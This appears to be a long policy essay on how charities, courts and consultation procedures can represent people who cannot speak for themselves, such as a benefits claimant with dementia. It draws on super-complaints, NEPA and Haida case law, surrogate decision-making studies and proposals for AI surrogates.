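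Their remedy for both captured and zealous groups was to make the group's position contestable. They took the idea from economics, where a company with no competitors may still keep its prices down if a rival could easily enter the market. The group's members should be able to see the deals it makes and vote out its representative, and other groups should be able to compete for its seat. Most members will never read the minutes, but it is enough if a few do and the representative knows it.

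*Tripartism* gives an example from the early 1980s, when one of its authors was at the Australian Federation of Consumer Organizations. The federation could afford to send people to only about 50 of the committees that write product standards. It declined some of the other invitations "for the time being" but asked for the drafts and minutes, so those committees knew it might still turn up. The article also mentions two ways to choose which groups get a seat. Political parties could name them in their election platforms, or the state could give every citizen vouchers to pass on to groups they support.

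Ruth can't read minutes, vote or spend a voucher. Her daughter, a rival charity or a judge would have to contest the charity's position for her. Ayres and Braithwaite describe nursing-home residents, who are in a similar situation, as arguably the least powerful people in modern societies, but they think residents can still be useful opponents. If a home promises hot meals, the residents' council can check every day, while the inspector comes once a year. This works for residents who can complain about a cold meal, as some of Ruth's neighbours with dementia probably could.

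*Self-interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of the book, concludes that Ayres and Braithwaite underrate the subtle ways in which interest groups exert influence, and that their proposals probably won't make regulation serve the general welfare. Ayres and Braithwaite said that they had made a theoretical case, not a practical proposal. The results that consumer advocates and associations have obtained in court are a better test of that case.

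### Super-complaints

British law gives some advocates a weaker power, the super-complaint, which requires a regulator to respond. It began in consumer law with the Enterprise Act 2002, which lets consumer bodies designated by the government complain to the competition authority about a feature of a market that significantly harms consumers. The authority then has 90 days to say publicly what it will do, if anything, and why.

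The Online Safety Act 2023 created a similar type of complaint, made to the communications regulator, Ofcom, about online services such as social media platforms. According to Ofcom's *Statement and Guidance* (2025), these complaints are meant to bring systemic issues to its attention. SCL's *Super-complaints regime for online safety due to come into force* (2025) lists the grounds as significant harm to users or the public, a significant adverse effect on their freedom of expression, and any other significant adverse impact on them. A charity might complain, for example, that a platform's recommendation algorithm steers people with dementia towards scams.

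The UK Government's *The Online Safety Super-Complaints (Eligibility and Procedural Matters) Regulations 2025* (2025), which took effect on 31 December 2025, set out who can bring a super-complaint. The complainant must represent users or members of the public, and Ofcom must be able to rely on it to act independently of the platforms. Receiving money from a platform or having a platform's representative on its board does not automatically disqualify it. The complainant must also contribute regularly to public debate as an expert on online safety, which favours established organisations over a group of aggrieved relatives.

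Ofcom has 30 days to decide whether a new complainant is eligible, and then 90 days to respond in writing with reasons. It must also publish a summary. The process takes up to 120 days, or longer if Ofcom asks for more information. A complainant that Ofcom approved within the past five years can get an eligibility decision in 15 days.

Ofcom must reject a complaint from an ineligible body, or from one that complained less than six months earlier. It may reject a complaint that lacks proper evidence, repeats a recent one or covers something a court or another regulator is already considering. If the complaint concerns a single service, the body must show that the issue is particularly important or affects a particularly large number of people. Which? (2025), the consumer association, told Ofcom that its draft guidance would make complaints "very challenging" even for organisations with robust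 evidence. Ofcom published the final version in February 2026.

Ofcom can also accept a super-complaint, take it seriously and do nothing about it. The regulations require a reasoned answer, but they don't suspend the feature while Ofcom considers the complaint, so a super-complaint can't block anything by itself. The EU's AI Act also lets people complain to a regulator, but the British procedure adds a deadline for the answer. Unlike Ayres and Braithwaite's group, a complainant has to find its own evidence, can't take part in negotiations and can't sue the platform in Ofcom's place.

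### Contesting an AI company

The philosophical case for opposition draws heavily on Philip Pettit, an Irish political philosopher in the republican tradition. He argues that a person is free only if nobody can interfere with her at will. Ruth isn't free in this sense if her payments depend on an official's kindness, since a less kind official may take over next year. Elections don't solve the problem, because most voters may never notice a threat to a small group. Citizens therefore need to be able to challenge particular decisions between elections, and Pettit calls a system that lets them do so a contestatory democracy.

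Cohen and Suzor (2024) draw on this idea in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*. In their account, citizens can use institutions such as courts and ombudsmen to challenge decisions that they think do not track the public interest. A general veto fits the theory badly, because its holder could interfere with everyone else at will. Ruth complicates the theory because, unlike Pettit's citizen, she needs somebody to bring her challenge for her, and that person gains some power over her. So she also needs a way for other people to contest what her advocate does.

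Cohen and Suzor apply the idea to companies that develop AI, which increasingly say they want public input. The company usually picks the participants and the questions, then decides what to do with the answers. Cohen and Suzor identify three conditions that outsiders need to contest the company's decisions.

Advocates first need to be able to organise. Most appeal procedures handle one person's complaint about one decision, and courts often require proof that a particular system injured a particular claimant. Cohen and Suzor want groups to be able to appeal together and to help write the rules as well as enforce them. They recommend using several routes at once, because pressure on one can help another. In Australia, a whistle-blower, class actions, an ombudsman and a Royal Commission all helped expose the government's unlawful "robodebt" scheme. Cohen and Suzor also warn that a wider right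 to sue won't achieve much if no law limits what the company may do. If the law lets a benefits office close a case whenever a claimant doesn't reply, a charity challenging the closure can lose even with excellent lawyers.

The second condition is separation of powers. A company should not make its own rules, apply them and judge the complaints. Cohen and Suzor prefer many partly independent people checking one another to a single body that can overrule everyone. They borrow an example from drug manufacturing, where a production manager who wants to overrule a bad finding from quality control needs the chief executive's signature. Similarly, the benefits office could be allowed to overrule the charity's objection only if the director signed, so she could not later claim that nobody had told her.

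One argument against vetoes is that someone who can refuse or dismiss has no formal incentive to explain why. In late 2023 the non-profit board that controlled the AI company OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, without giving staff and investors clear reasons. Employees threatened to resign, investors applied pressure, and Altman returned while most of the board left. The board might have lost even if it had explained its decision, since its opponents had money and the company's expertise, but without an explanation it had little chance of persuading anybody. An advocate who has to persuade a tribunal must at least prepare an argument.

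The third condition is independent information. A platform that publishes an archive of political adverts decides what goes into it, and Cohen and Suzor cite evidence that this has influenced what journalists cover. They suggest auditors who sell no other services to the company, a public system for reporting incidents, and something like freedom-of-information requests to private firms. These measures would fill a gap in Ayres and Braithwaite's tripartism, which gives the group whatever the regulator knows. If the regulator knows only what the company has told it, the group will learn nothing more from the regulator.

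### When the ruling comes too late

Even if the charity had all of these rights and won its case, the ruling could come after Ruth's eviction. Supporters of a veto regard this as the decisive weakness of opposition, because the review would end too late to prevent the harm. An office that wants to save money may also find it convenient to drag out cases it will lose, because many claimants will give up or die before the ruling.

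The usual reply is that the law can suspend the decision without giving the advocate a veto. Ayres and Braithwaite mention in passing a safety representative who can stop production until conditions are safe again. The representative can do this before anyone has proved a breach in court. The power isn't a veto as long as someone else decides when conditions are safe.

The cost of suspension depends on which decisions it covers. Suppose each of the 1,000 claimants receives £400 a month and the tribunal takes five months. Suspending every closure would cost £2 million, some of it paid to people who don't qualify. Suspending only the 80 closures that affect people with dementia would cost £160,000. The office can ask a claimant to repay £2,000, perhaps in instalments, but no tribunal can give Ruth back a flat that somebody else now lives in. That is a good reason to suspend her closure automatically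 and to make most of the other 920 claimants ask a judge for a suspension.

Delay can also work like a veto. If a company must launch a product before Christmas, a five-month suspension amounts to a refusal, and an advocate with a weak case could threaten one to extract concessions. The law could limit the automatic suspension to three weeks and require a hearing before it ends. To extend it, the advocate would have to show that it had an arguable case and that waiting would do less harm than going ahead. Ruth's charity could probably show both in an afternoon with a doctor's note and a letter from the landlord.

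## The case for consultation without power to block

People who would let the charity comment but not block worry about the delay a block would cause, even when the advocate has a good case. Suppose the benefits office also uses its software to approve new claims, which takes the software a day and a caseworker six weeks. Three hundred people claim each month. If a judge switches the software off for five months to protect Ruth and the other 79, 1,500 people will wait about six weeks longer for their first payment, and some will fall behind on rent. They won't call a charity about it because they don't know the software exists, and no charity represents people whose claims could have gone through faster.

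So there are silent people on both sides, and the advocate speaks for only one side. Supporters of consultation think whoever weighs the two groups' interests should be someone others can dismiss. The director of the office answers to a minister, and the minister answers to voters. A company's managers answer to its owners, and to the courts if they break the law. Ruth's charity answers to its trustees and donors. If it blocks good software, the 1,500 claimants suffer and cannot remove the trustees. On this view, the office should listen to the charity early and then decide. A charity that dislikes the result can go to the newspapers or to Parliament.

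### What procedure costs

Much of the legal argument about delay comes from *The Procedure Fetish* (Bagley 2019), which is about American federal agencies. Bagley uses "proceduralism" for all the formal legal obstacles an agency must clear before it can act, such as studies, public notice, replies to comments and court review. He accepts that they do some good but objects that they add up. Each one takes staff time, and because the same few managers oversee many projects, even a small requirement can delay other projects. Delay then helps opponents of the action, because they have longer to lobby and the next election may bring in officials friendlier to them.

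Courts can also stop an agency outright. Bagley cites research in which about one in three challenges to agency action succeeded on some ground. Agencies respond by weakening or dropping the actions most likely to end in court, so judges influence even actions that never reach them. The White House office that reviews major rules has a similar effect. About four dozen people there review between 415 and 831 significant actions a year. They can reject a rule but can do little to make an agency write one.

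Bagley also argues that rights to challenge mostly help the people who stand to lose from an agency's action. A carmaker can tell a court what a new safety standard will cost it, but drivers can't know which of them a stricter standard would save. When a consumer group challenged one vehicle standard as too weak, the court dismissed the case because it considered the extra risk to drivers too speculative. Courts also rarely review an agency's decision not to enforce a rule. The people who would have gained from action therefore have little they can challenge in court, much like the 1,500 claimants.

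The argument is an awkward fit for Ruth's case, though. Bagley thinks procedure favours the status quo, and Ruth already receives a monthly payment, so she needs a bias towards leaving things alone. That bias hurts someone still waiting for a first payment, and it could help an AI developer delay a safety rule. Bagley names AI among the new technologies to which an overburdened state will respond too slowly, so his argument supports a regulator that can restrict a harmful system quickly as much as an office that can adopt a useful one quickly.

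Bagley's evidence is also weaker than his argument, and he partly concedes this when he says that good evidence on the effects of most procedures is lacking. Two studies counted federal rules over several decades and found that agencies issued many of them, fairly quickly. Bagley replies that the complaint concerns economically significant rules, and that an agency afraid of lawsuits may issue many weak rules instead of a few strong ones. That's plausible but hard to test, because nobody can count the rules that agencies never proposed.

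In *Progressive Textualism in Administrative Law*, Kovacs (2019) replied that Bagley had not said where reformers should find the law that currently binds agencies, and pointed them to the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. By Bagley's account, that statute required fairly little of agencies until judges read more into it. According to an essay published by the Niskanen Center, "abundance" liberals, including the journalist Ezra Klein, have since embraced Bagley's article.

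### Too many people who can refuse

A related argument is that when too many people can refuse the use of a resource, nobody may end up using it. In 1998 the American law professor Michael Heller described Moscow shops that stood empty while traders sold goods from kiosks on the pavement outside. Several bodies each held some right over a shop, such as the right to lease it or to collect the rent, and any of them could keep a tenant out. Heller called this the tragedy of the anticommons, in contrast to the more familiar tragedy of the commons, in which too many people can use a resource and they wear it out.

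This can happen even if nobody behaves foolishly. Suppose 100 benefits offices could adopt a tool that is worth £1,000 to the first office, £2,000 to the second, and so on up to £100,000 for the last. Each advocate has a veto and will consent only if the office pays for certain safeguards, such as telephone calls. An office adopts the tool if it is worth more than the total cost of the safeguards. Each advocate wants as much money as possible spent on its own safeguards across all the offices.

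If the other advocates ask for *S* thousand pounds in total, an advocate who asks for *x* thousand gets *x*(100 − *S* − *x*) thousand pounds' worth of safeguards. That amount is largest when *x* = (100 − *S*)/2. If all *n* advocates reason this way, each asks for 100/(*n* + 1) thousand pounds.

| Advocates with a veto | Each asks for | Total cost per office | Offices that adopt the tool | Total spent on safeguards |
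|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £50,000 | £50,000 | 50 | £2.5 million |
| 4 | £20,000 | £80,000 | 20 | £1.6 million |
| 9 | £10,000 | £90,000 | 10 | £0.9 million |

Each of the nine advocates asks for much less than the single advocate does, yet far fewer offices adopt the tool. Total spending on safeguards falls, so the people the safeguards would protect are worse off too.

The model leaves out the possibility that the nine could agree on a joint list of demands and do as well as one. It also assumes that the tool is worth having, but software that wrongly closes people's cases may be better left unused. Finally, it covers only vetoes, and an advocate can't hold out for much if a tribunal can overrule an unreasonable objection. The argument is therefore a good reason not to hand out nine vetoes, but a weak one against giving one charity a right of appeal.

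### The railway in Utah

The US Supreme Court showed a similar impatience with delay in a 2025 case about the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to report on the significant environmental effects of certain projects before approving them. Like the impact assessments that the EU's AI Act requires from some deployers, the report informs a decision but does not dictate it.

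*The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (Kranz and Perls, 2025) describes how the dispute began. A railway company and seven Utah counties wanted an 88-mile line to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin, and the federal Surface Transportation Board approved it. Eagle County, in neighbouring Colorado, and several environmental groups sued, and in 2023 an appeal court cancelled the approval. The Board's report had covered the railway, but not the extra drilling in the basin or refining on the Gulf Coast.

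The Supreme Court reversed that ruling 8–0, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*. The Court held that judges owe agencies substantial deference over these reports, and that the Board did not have to study projects separate in time or place from the railway. Extracts in Rieders Travis' *Administrative Law-NEPA-Deference to Administration* show that Justice Kavanaugh called the law "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock", and that the delay bothered him. The Board's report ran to more than 3,600 pages, and construction still had not begun more than three years after the approval.

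Kavanaugh wrote that the opponents' objections to the project might or might not be persuasive, but that they belonged in the political process. He wrote that citizens could not use the courts to "delay or block" a project because of the effects of other, separate projects. Three justices agreed with the result on the narrower ground that the Board had no legal power to refuse the railway because of harm done by the products it would carry. Justice Sotomayor, who wrote for them, criticised the majority for relying on policy.

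The decision's passage on remedies may matter to an advocate as much as the deference it gives agencies. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* notes that a court that sends a faulty report back to the agency does not always have to cancel the project's approval in the meantime. Marotta, in *Deference Is King, Downstream Effects Are Dead Post-Seven County*, expects more projects to proceed even where a court finds an error. An advocate could therefore win the case without stopping construction.

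Eagle County can reasonably be expected to use the political process, since it has officials, lawyers and voters. That process is less useful to people who don't know about a decision, and no use to people who haven't been born. Kranz and Perls also doubt that the ruling will speed things up. They warn that if agencies use it to cut back public comment, more opponents may sue, and projects could take longer than before. If they are right, consultation saves time only as long as people believe agencies are listening to them.

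### A duty to consult without a duty to agree

Canadian law makes consultation much more demanding while still leaving the decision with the government. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Haida Nation v. British Columbia (Minister of Forests)* (2004) concerned islands off the Pacific coast that the Haida people had claimed for more than 100 years. British Columbia had licensed a forestry firm to cut trees there in 1961. It let Weyerhaeuser take over the licence in 1999 and replaced the licence for the third time in 2000. The Haida had not consented to any of this. They had not yet proved their title in court, and by the time they did, the old red cedars that mattered to their culture might be gone.

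The court held that the province had a legal duty to consult them anyway. The duty begins when a government knows, or ought to know, that an Aboriginal right may exist and is considering something that might harm it. How much consultation the government owes depends on how strong the claim looks at first sight and how serious the harm could be. If the claim is weak or the likely harm is minor, the government may only have to give notice, disclose information and discuss any concerns. If the claim is strong, the right matters a great deal and money could not compensate for the damage, the government may have to hear submissions, give the group a formal part in the decision and explain in writing how its concerns affected the outcome.

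Good-faith consultation can also oblige the government to change its plans. When the claim is strong, the government may have to avoid irreparable harm or reduce the damage until the claim is resolved. But the court said explicitly that this gives the claimants no veto. Neither side has to agree, and the claimants must not take unreasonable positions just to prevent a decision. Consent becomes relevant only once a group has proved its right, and even then it often isn't relevant.

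Judges enforce the duty mainly by reviewing the process. They can set a decision aside if the government misjudged how serious the matter was or consulted unreasonably, but they do not ask whether they would have decided the same way. The Haida therefore had some power to block, because they could challenge a sham consultation in court, but that power lasted only until the government had consulted properly.

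If the benefits office owed Ruth's charity a duty like this, it would have to notify the charity of a new typeface for the review letter and perhaps discuss it. A rule that could cause people with dementia to lose their homes would require evidence, a formal role for the charity and written reasons, and the office might have to keep paying Ruth during the talks. The office would also have to consult the charity before it bought the software. The court similarly said that consultation about logging had to take place when the province granted or renewed a licence, because the important planning happened then.

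A legislature would have to create such a duty, because the Canadian one rests on the Crown's relationship with Aboriginal peoples and doesn't extend to benefit claimants. The Canadian duty also binds only governments. The court held that Weyerhaeuser did not owe the Haida a duty to consult, so the analogy wouldn't support imposing one on a private AI developer. And the Haida had their own council to speak for them, whereas the charity would have to guess some of what Ruth wants.

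### The ethics board and the Taser drone

Sherry Arnstein, whose 1969 ladder of participation Mushkani and colleagues adapted, would have regarded the charity's meeting with suspicion. She had worked on citizen participation for the US government, and she drew her examples from programmes meant to improve poor neighbourhoods. She classed consultation, the fourth of her eight rungs, as a form of tokenism because the people consulted cannot make sure that anyone acts on what they say. Without a redistribution of power, she wrote, participation is "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless". Officials can claim to have considered every side while the same side keeps benefiting. However, Arnstein classified programmes and did not measure how often consultation changed a decision.

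Axon, the American police equipment company that makes the Taser stun gun, later provided a good example for her. It had an AI ethics board of outside experts who could advise but not decide. In 2022 the board voted 8–4 against even a limited police trial of a drone carrying a Taser. That May, a gunman murdered 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings, a much broader use than the trial the board had rejected. The board objected publicly. Smith paused the project on 5 June, and the next day nine board members announced their resignation, saying they had pleaded with the company to hold back.

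An oversight board with a veto, as van Geuns proposes, could have stopped the plan before the announcement. Axon's board had only its reputation to use, and how much that achieved is unclear because many other people were also protesting before the pause. Smith also paused the work without renouncing it.

Axon had taken the board's advice before. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on police body cameras, partly because the technology was not reliable enough, and the company agreed not to sell it for the time being. One explanation for the difference is that the 2019 advice gave Axon useful information about a product it could do without, whereas Smith had wanted the drone for years and already knew the objections. Two decisions by one company can't establish that, but they are what one would expect if advice works mainly when the people receiving it have little objection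 to following it.

More recent exercises are hard to interpret for a similar reason. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that it had asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave. It compared their answers with its Model Spec, which sets out how it intends the models to behave, and changed some of the text where the two differed. But OpenAI ran the survey and chose which changes to accept, and rewording a document is a much smaller concession than giving up a product.

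The British government had more to lose when it consulted on copyright. In December 2024 it proposed letting AI developers train models on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out. It received about 11,500 responses, and only 3% of those who answered its online survey supported that option. By March 2026 it had dropped the option as its preferred policy. But the respondents had Elton John and other famous musicians, newspapers and much of the House of Lords on their side, and a department may not give way to a dementia charity that lacks such allies.

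### Information or motive

Suppose it costs £10 to telephone each of the 80 people with dementia, or £800 in all, and closing their cases saves the office £32,000 a month. A director who believes these people ignored the letter because they no longer need the money is mistaken about a fact. If the charity explains that people with dementia often leave their post unopened, she will probably pay for the calls, so giving the charity power to block would add little except legal fees.

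A different director has orders to save £32,000 a month and suspects that many of the 80 are still eligible. She may prefer not to see the charity's evidence, because a written warning in the file would look bad later. If she is in charge, supporters of guardianship are probably right that consultation will achieve little for Ruth beyond larger print on the envelope.

The charity can't know the director's motives, and she may not be sure of them herself. But it can ask what she would have to give up to take the advice, and whether the office has ever taken advice that required it to give up a lot. If the answers are discouraging, or if Ruth could lose her home before anyone finds out, a right to be heard is not enough. That right is probably enough when the office would give up little by making the change and the director wants to pay the right people, provided the charity knows something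 about Ruth that the office doesn't.

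## Whether a human or AI surrogate can know what the represented party wants

Ruth's charity knows that people with dementia often leave their post unopened, but it probably knows much less about Ruth. It would be guessing if it told the office that she would welcome a weekly phone call, or told a tribunal that she would hate to move in with her daughter. A surrogate can fail her by guessing wrong, or by guessing right and doing nothing because he thinks she is mistaken or because acting would be a nuisance.

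### Deciding as she would, or for her good

Substituted judgment means deciding as the represented person would have decided. If Ruth refused a flu jab every winter while she was well, a surrogate following this standard refuses it for her now, however foolish he thinks that is. Best interests means deciding by what is good for her, so a surrogate using it would probably accept the jab. The usual order is to try substituted judgment first and fall back on best interests when nobody can tell what the person would have wanted. English law partly merges the two. The Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires whoever decides for a person to act in her best interests and to consider her past and present wishes.

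Young children have never been competent to decide for themselves, so a surrogate cannot look to wishes they formed when competent and must rely mostly on their best interests. American courts often appoint a guardian ad litem, who represents a child in a single case and tells the judge what would be best for the child, even if the child asks for something else. If a 12-year-old wants to go home to a violent father, for example, her guardian may argue against it.

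Substituted judgment can be ambiguous even for an adult with a long record of choices. Suppose Ruth always said she would rather die than live in a care home, and now she lives in one and sings at lunch. Her surrogate may know both facts and still not know which should guide the decision.

### How often relatives guess right

Stone thought he could tell from yellow patches that his lawn wanted water. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) pooled 16 studies of how well people predict which medical treatments another person would want, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The patients said which treatments they would want in imagined situations, such as being in a coma on a ventilator after a stroke. The surrogates, whom the patients had chosen or who were next of kin, separately predicted the patients' answers. Across 151 scenarios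 and 19,526 pairs of answers, the surrogates were right 68% of the time.

That is better than chance, which is a low standard. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), by the same three researchers, compared surrogates with a crude rule that used no information about the individual patient. The rule predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. The researchers based the rule on surveys of what most Americans want. It was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates in 78.4% of the same cases. Both did better than 68%, probably because the comparison left out many of the harder scenarios.

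So on average, knowing the patient seems to have added almost nothing to accuracy. But two equally accurate methods can be wrong about different people. Suppose 78 out of 100 people would refuse treatment in a permanent coma and 22 would want it. A rule that always predicts refusal is right 78% of the time, but it is wrong about all 22 who would want treatment, and they are the people who most need somebody who knows them. Relatives who are also right 78% of the time may get some of the 22 right.

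The 2006 review found that neither discussing patients' wishes with their families beforehand nor letting patients choose their own surrogates improved accuracy. A 2025 article, *I Wish I Knew*, reports similar findings from later research. People who have discussed the subject are less likely to say they don't know what their partner wants, but they may be no more likely to be right. Discussion could therefore make matters worse, since a surrogate who admits to not knowing might ask someone.

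In *Nurse-led advance care planning with older people who have end-stage kidney disease*, a small feasibility trial published in 2020, only ten surrogates took part fully, and three of them moved towards the patient's views on at least one point. Many patients could not say what they would want in specific situations, and eight were content to let their family and the medical staff decide what was best. Some of them may have had no settled wish for anyone to predict.

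Surrogates probably make some errors because people assume others want what they want. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in relationships to make imaginary end-of-life decisions for themselves and their partners. Participants tended to predict that their partners would choose much as they would. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that surrogates believed they should follow their partner's wishes but could not put their own aside entirely. It attributes some of the errors to differences in how much risk partners will accept, so a surrogate can know what his wife values and still choose something she wouldn't.

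*When Life Imitates Art* (2014) compares these tests to the *Newlywed Game*, an American television quiz in which couples guess each other's answers, and argues that they reveal little about how surrogates decide in real hospitals. The tests also can't show what patients want once they are incapacitated, because by then nobody can ask them. The 68% figure therefore measures how often surrogates agreed with a healthier person's guess about what she would want later.

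The figure also doesn't apply to Ruth's benefits. Healthy people disagree about breathing machines, but very few eligible claimants would choose to lose their payments. The charity can therefore object to the closure with some confidence even if nobody there has met her. If it is wrong, Ruth gets money she can give back. It should be much less confident about whether she wants a social worker visiting her at home. A surrogate with the power to keep things as they are for a few weeks needs to know far less about her than one with the power to decide how she lives.

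### The representative who wanted her to stay

In a 2015 English case, a surrogate failed mainly for reasons other than a lack of information. 39 Essex Chambers, a set of barristers' chambers, summarises the case in *AJ v a Local Authority* (2015). AJ was an elderly woman with vascular dementia who lived in an annexe of her niece's house. In June 2013 the niece and her husband, Mr C, took her to a care home before they went on holiday. The placement was nominally for a fortnight, but the couple had told the council that they could not go on caring for her as before, and the council hoped she would stay. AJ said on arrival that she did not want to be there and repeatedly asked to leave.

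English law lets a council authorise a care home to detain someone who lacks capacity, but the council must then appoint a representative to keep in contact with her, represent her and support her. According to SCIE's *Role of the paid representative and 39C IMCA*, the official code of practice says this can include asking for a review, using complaints procedures and applying to the Court of Protection, which can end the detention.

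The council appointed Mr C as AJ's representative. AJ had signed a power of attorney in favour of him and his wife, which gave them a say in the choice. Mr C immediately pointed out that he had a conflict of interest, because he thought AJ should be in residential care but would have to help her argue that she shouldn't. The council's assessor therefore also arranged for an independent advocate to help AJ and Mr C understand and use their rights. The advocate and Mr C did not speak properly until November, when the advocate realised that Mr C was not going to start proceedings. The advocate began them himself in December, almost six months after AJ arrived. By the time lawyers were pursuing the case, AJ's condition had got worse and no home-care agency would take her on, so the lawyers did not press the challenge to her detention.

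The judge, Mr Justice Baker, ruled that the council had breached AJ's rights. It should have sought authorisation before she moved, and it should never have appointed Mr C. A person is eligible to be a representative only if he will take appropriate steps to support a challenge to the detention. Baker said a relative who favours the placement and helped to arrange it is likely to find this difficult, so councils must scrutinise such appointments very carefully. They must also monitor the representative and replace him if he does too little. As a last resort, a council should consider bringing a court challenge to its own decision.

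AJ did not have to show that she would have won. Baker relied on European human rights cases in which judges guaranteed a fair review of detention whatever its likely result, and objected to making access to a court depend on someone who supported the detention. Mr C may have been right that she was better off in care, but he was the wrong person to decide whether a judge should hear her complaint.

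According to a footnote to a later summary by 39 Essex Chambers, AJ objected to the home but was also adamant that she did not want to appeal. She wanted nothing to do with lawyers and expected Mr C and his wife to get her out. A representative would have had to go against her stated wish not to appeal in order to pursue her aim of leaving the home through the court.

Baker tried to deal with this in 2016, in five test cases about people with dementia. A representative must first ask whether the resident can request an application to the court, for which she need only understand that a court can end the arrangements. If she can't, he must consider whether her words and behaviour show that she would want one. He should normally visit more than once and talk to her carers, family and friends. Baker accepted that a resident may say no to an application when she wants one, or yes when she doesn't,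 because she may have little idea of what it is for. Once the representative concludes that she wants to go to court, he cannot refuse because he thinks it would be bad for her. He considers her best interests only when he has found no such wish and is deciding whether to apply himself.

The representative uses substituted judgment to decide whether to open the case, and a judge decides what happens to her. This division is sensible because a mistake by the representative leads only to an unnecessary hearing. He has no power to keep her in the home or take her out of it.

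In June 2026 the UK Supreme Court made it less likely that a resident will have a representative. Since 2014, courts had treated people as deprived of their liberty if they were under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Overhauls Deprivation Of Liberty Test In Landmark Judgment* explains that judges must now look at all the circumstances, including the purpose of the restrictions. A person who lacks capacity can also consent to her care by seeming content with it. She may then need no authorisation and so get no representative. The International Bar Association's *UK Supreme Court judgment prompts alarm and concern for vulnerable people* reports that the judgment alarmed disability rights charities.

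Someone who objects as AJ did should still be protected. *Contesting deprivation of liberty post-AGNI* (Open Justice Court of Protection, 2026) reports a judge saying that the case of a woman who was objecting as loudly and often as her condition allowed was not "a marginal situation". Quiet residents are more of a worry, because staff may mistake their silence for contentment, and that mistake rules out the representative who might have corrected it.

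An early decision under the new test shows how limited the replacement can be. Solicitors Journal's *Re AR* describes a 25-year-old man with severe learning disabilities who lived under constant supervision. The judge found that he did not understand the arrangements well enough to consent to them, but that they did not deprive him of his liberty. The council offered to pay for an independent advocate for twelve months, and the judge welcomed this without requiring a later review.

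### What an AI surrogate would be good at

Mr C was tired, fond of AJ and sure he was right. An AI representative instructed to apply to the court whenever a resident keeps asking to leave would have applied in June. It would not have needed a holiday or had any reason to want her room back. However, a rule sending every such case to court automatically would have had the same effect, without anyone having to ask an AI system what AJ was thinking.

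An AI surrogate is more useful when someone must work out what a person wants. In 2007, Shalowitz and his colleagues proposed improving their crude rule with data on how preferences vary with characteristics such as age, religion and education. A doctor would enter the patient's characteristics into a computer, which might predict a 90% chance that the patient would refuse antibiotics. They suggested that the prediction could inform relatives or replace them, or that people could choose between a computer and a relative while they were still well. Surveys suggest that most patients care more about an accurate prediction than about sparing their family stress.

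Many people dislike the idea of a computer deciding for them based on what similar people want. In 2024 the bioethicist Brian Earp and colleagues, including Wendler, responded by proposing a personalised patient preference predictor, a large language model further trained on one person's own material, such as her earlier treatment decisions. If it worked, it might recognise the 22 people in 100 whose wishes a general rule gets wrong. But it would need a good record, and many people have never written anything about resuscitation.

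*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler version tried in Singapore. Fifteen people aged 41 to 68 told an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o model about their preferences. They then considered whether they would want resuscitation in each of five scenarios, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives arguing at the bedside. The participants agreed with the agent 86.7% of the time.

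| Who made the prediction | What the prediction rested on | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Relatives and chosen surrogates, in all 16 studies | Knowing the patient | 68% |
| Relatives and chosen surrogates, in the scenarios used for the 2007 comparison | Knowing the patient | 78.4% |
| The crude rule, in the same scenarios | What most Americans want | 78.5% |
| Sim and colleagues' agent | What the person had just told it | 86.7% |

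The 86.7% in the last row isn't comparable with the other figures, because the scenarios were different and no relatives took part to make their own predictions. If all 15 people answered all five questions, 86.7% is 65 answers out of 75, which is compatible with a true rate from about 77% to 93%. The participants were also competent adults who had stated their preferences moments earlier, whereas a real surrogate might have to rely on what somebody said ten years ago. However, six of the 15 could not name a person they trusted to act for them. For them, the alternative to an AI surrogate may be a stranger, who probably wouldn't reach 68% accuracy.

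An AI surrogate is also cheaper. A charity with three caseworkers can't visit 80 people every week, but software could go through all their files overnight and answer the phone at 3 a.m. It is also easier to test than a human surrogate, such as a daughter, who could reasonably refuse to sit through the process. Researchers could hide some of a person's past choices from the system, ask it to predict them and count the mistakes. They could also put the same question in 50 different ways to see whether the answer changes.

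In *AI Agents in Global Governance*, Albrecht (2025) proposes using AI agents to represent whole groups in international organisations. He is working on a United Nations University project, "Ask Amina/Ask Abdalla", which uses animated characters to represent the experiences of refugees and combatants on the border between Sudan and Chad. A language model generates the characters' answers from documents that another AI agent helps to select. Officials could ask the characters about a proposed policy before it reached the camps, or diplomats could practise negotiating with them. Albrecht argues that this would help in crises where surveys are slow or dangerous.

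He says the agents should add to human participation, not replace it, because taking part is itself a right and people may lose trust in an institution that consults a copy of them. He also says communities should know about their agents and be able to opt out. Opting out is hard to guarantee, because a refugee who can't be surveyed may also never hear that an animated character represents her. Most refugees can speak for themselves if somebody makes the effort to reach them. A single character also has to give one answer where real refugees would disagree, so unusual views may be lost, as they are under the crude rule.

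### People without a record

Albrecht quotes researchers who speculate that an AI proxy could represent future generations in climate decisions. The proxy would speak fluently, but no one could check whether it was representing them accurately. Testing a surrogate means comparing its predictions with what the person chose, and neither newborn babies nor people who will be born in 2080 have made any choices to compare. Animals do make choices, such as between two kinds of bedding, but those choices don't show what they would want from a planning decision.

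An AI system can still help them. It could estimate how much groundwater a mine will leave for the people of 2080, and researchers could check its methods against what happened at older mines. It could notice that a baby's cry has changed. Such findings can inform a judgement about best interests, but somebody still has to decide how much water is enough. If the system produces the statement "we, the people of 2080, accept this mine", an official may mistake it for their consent.

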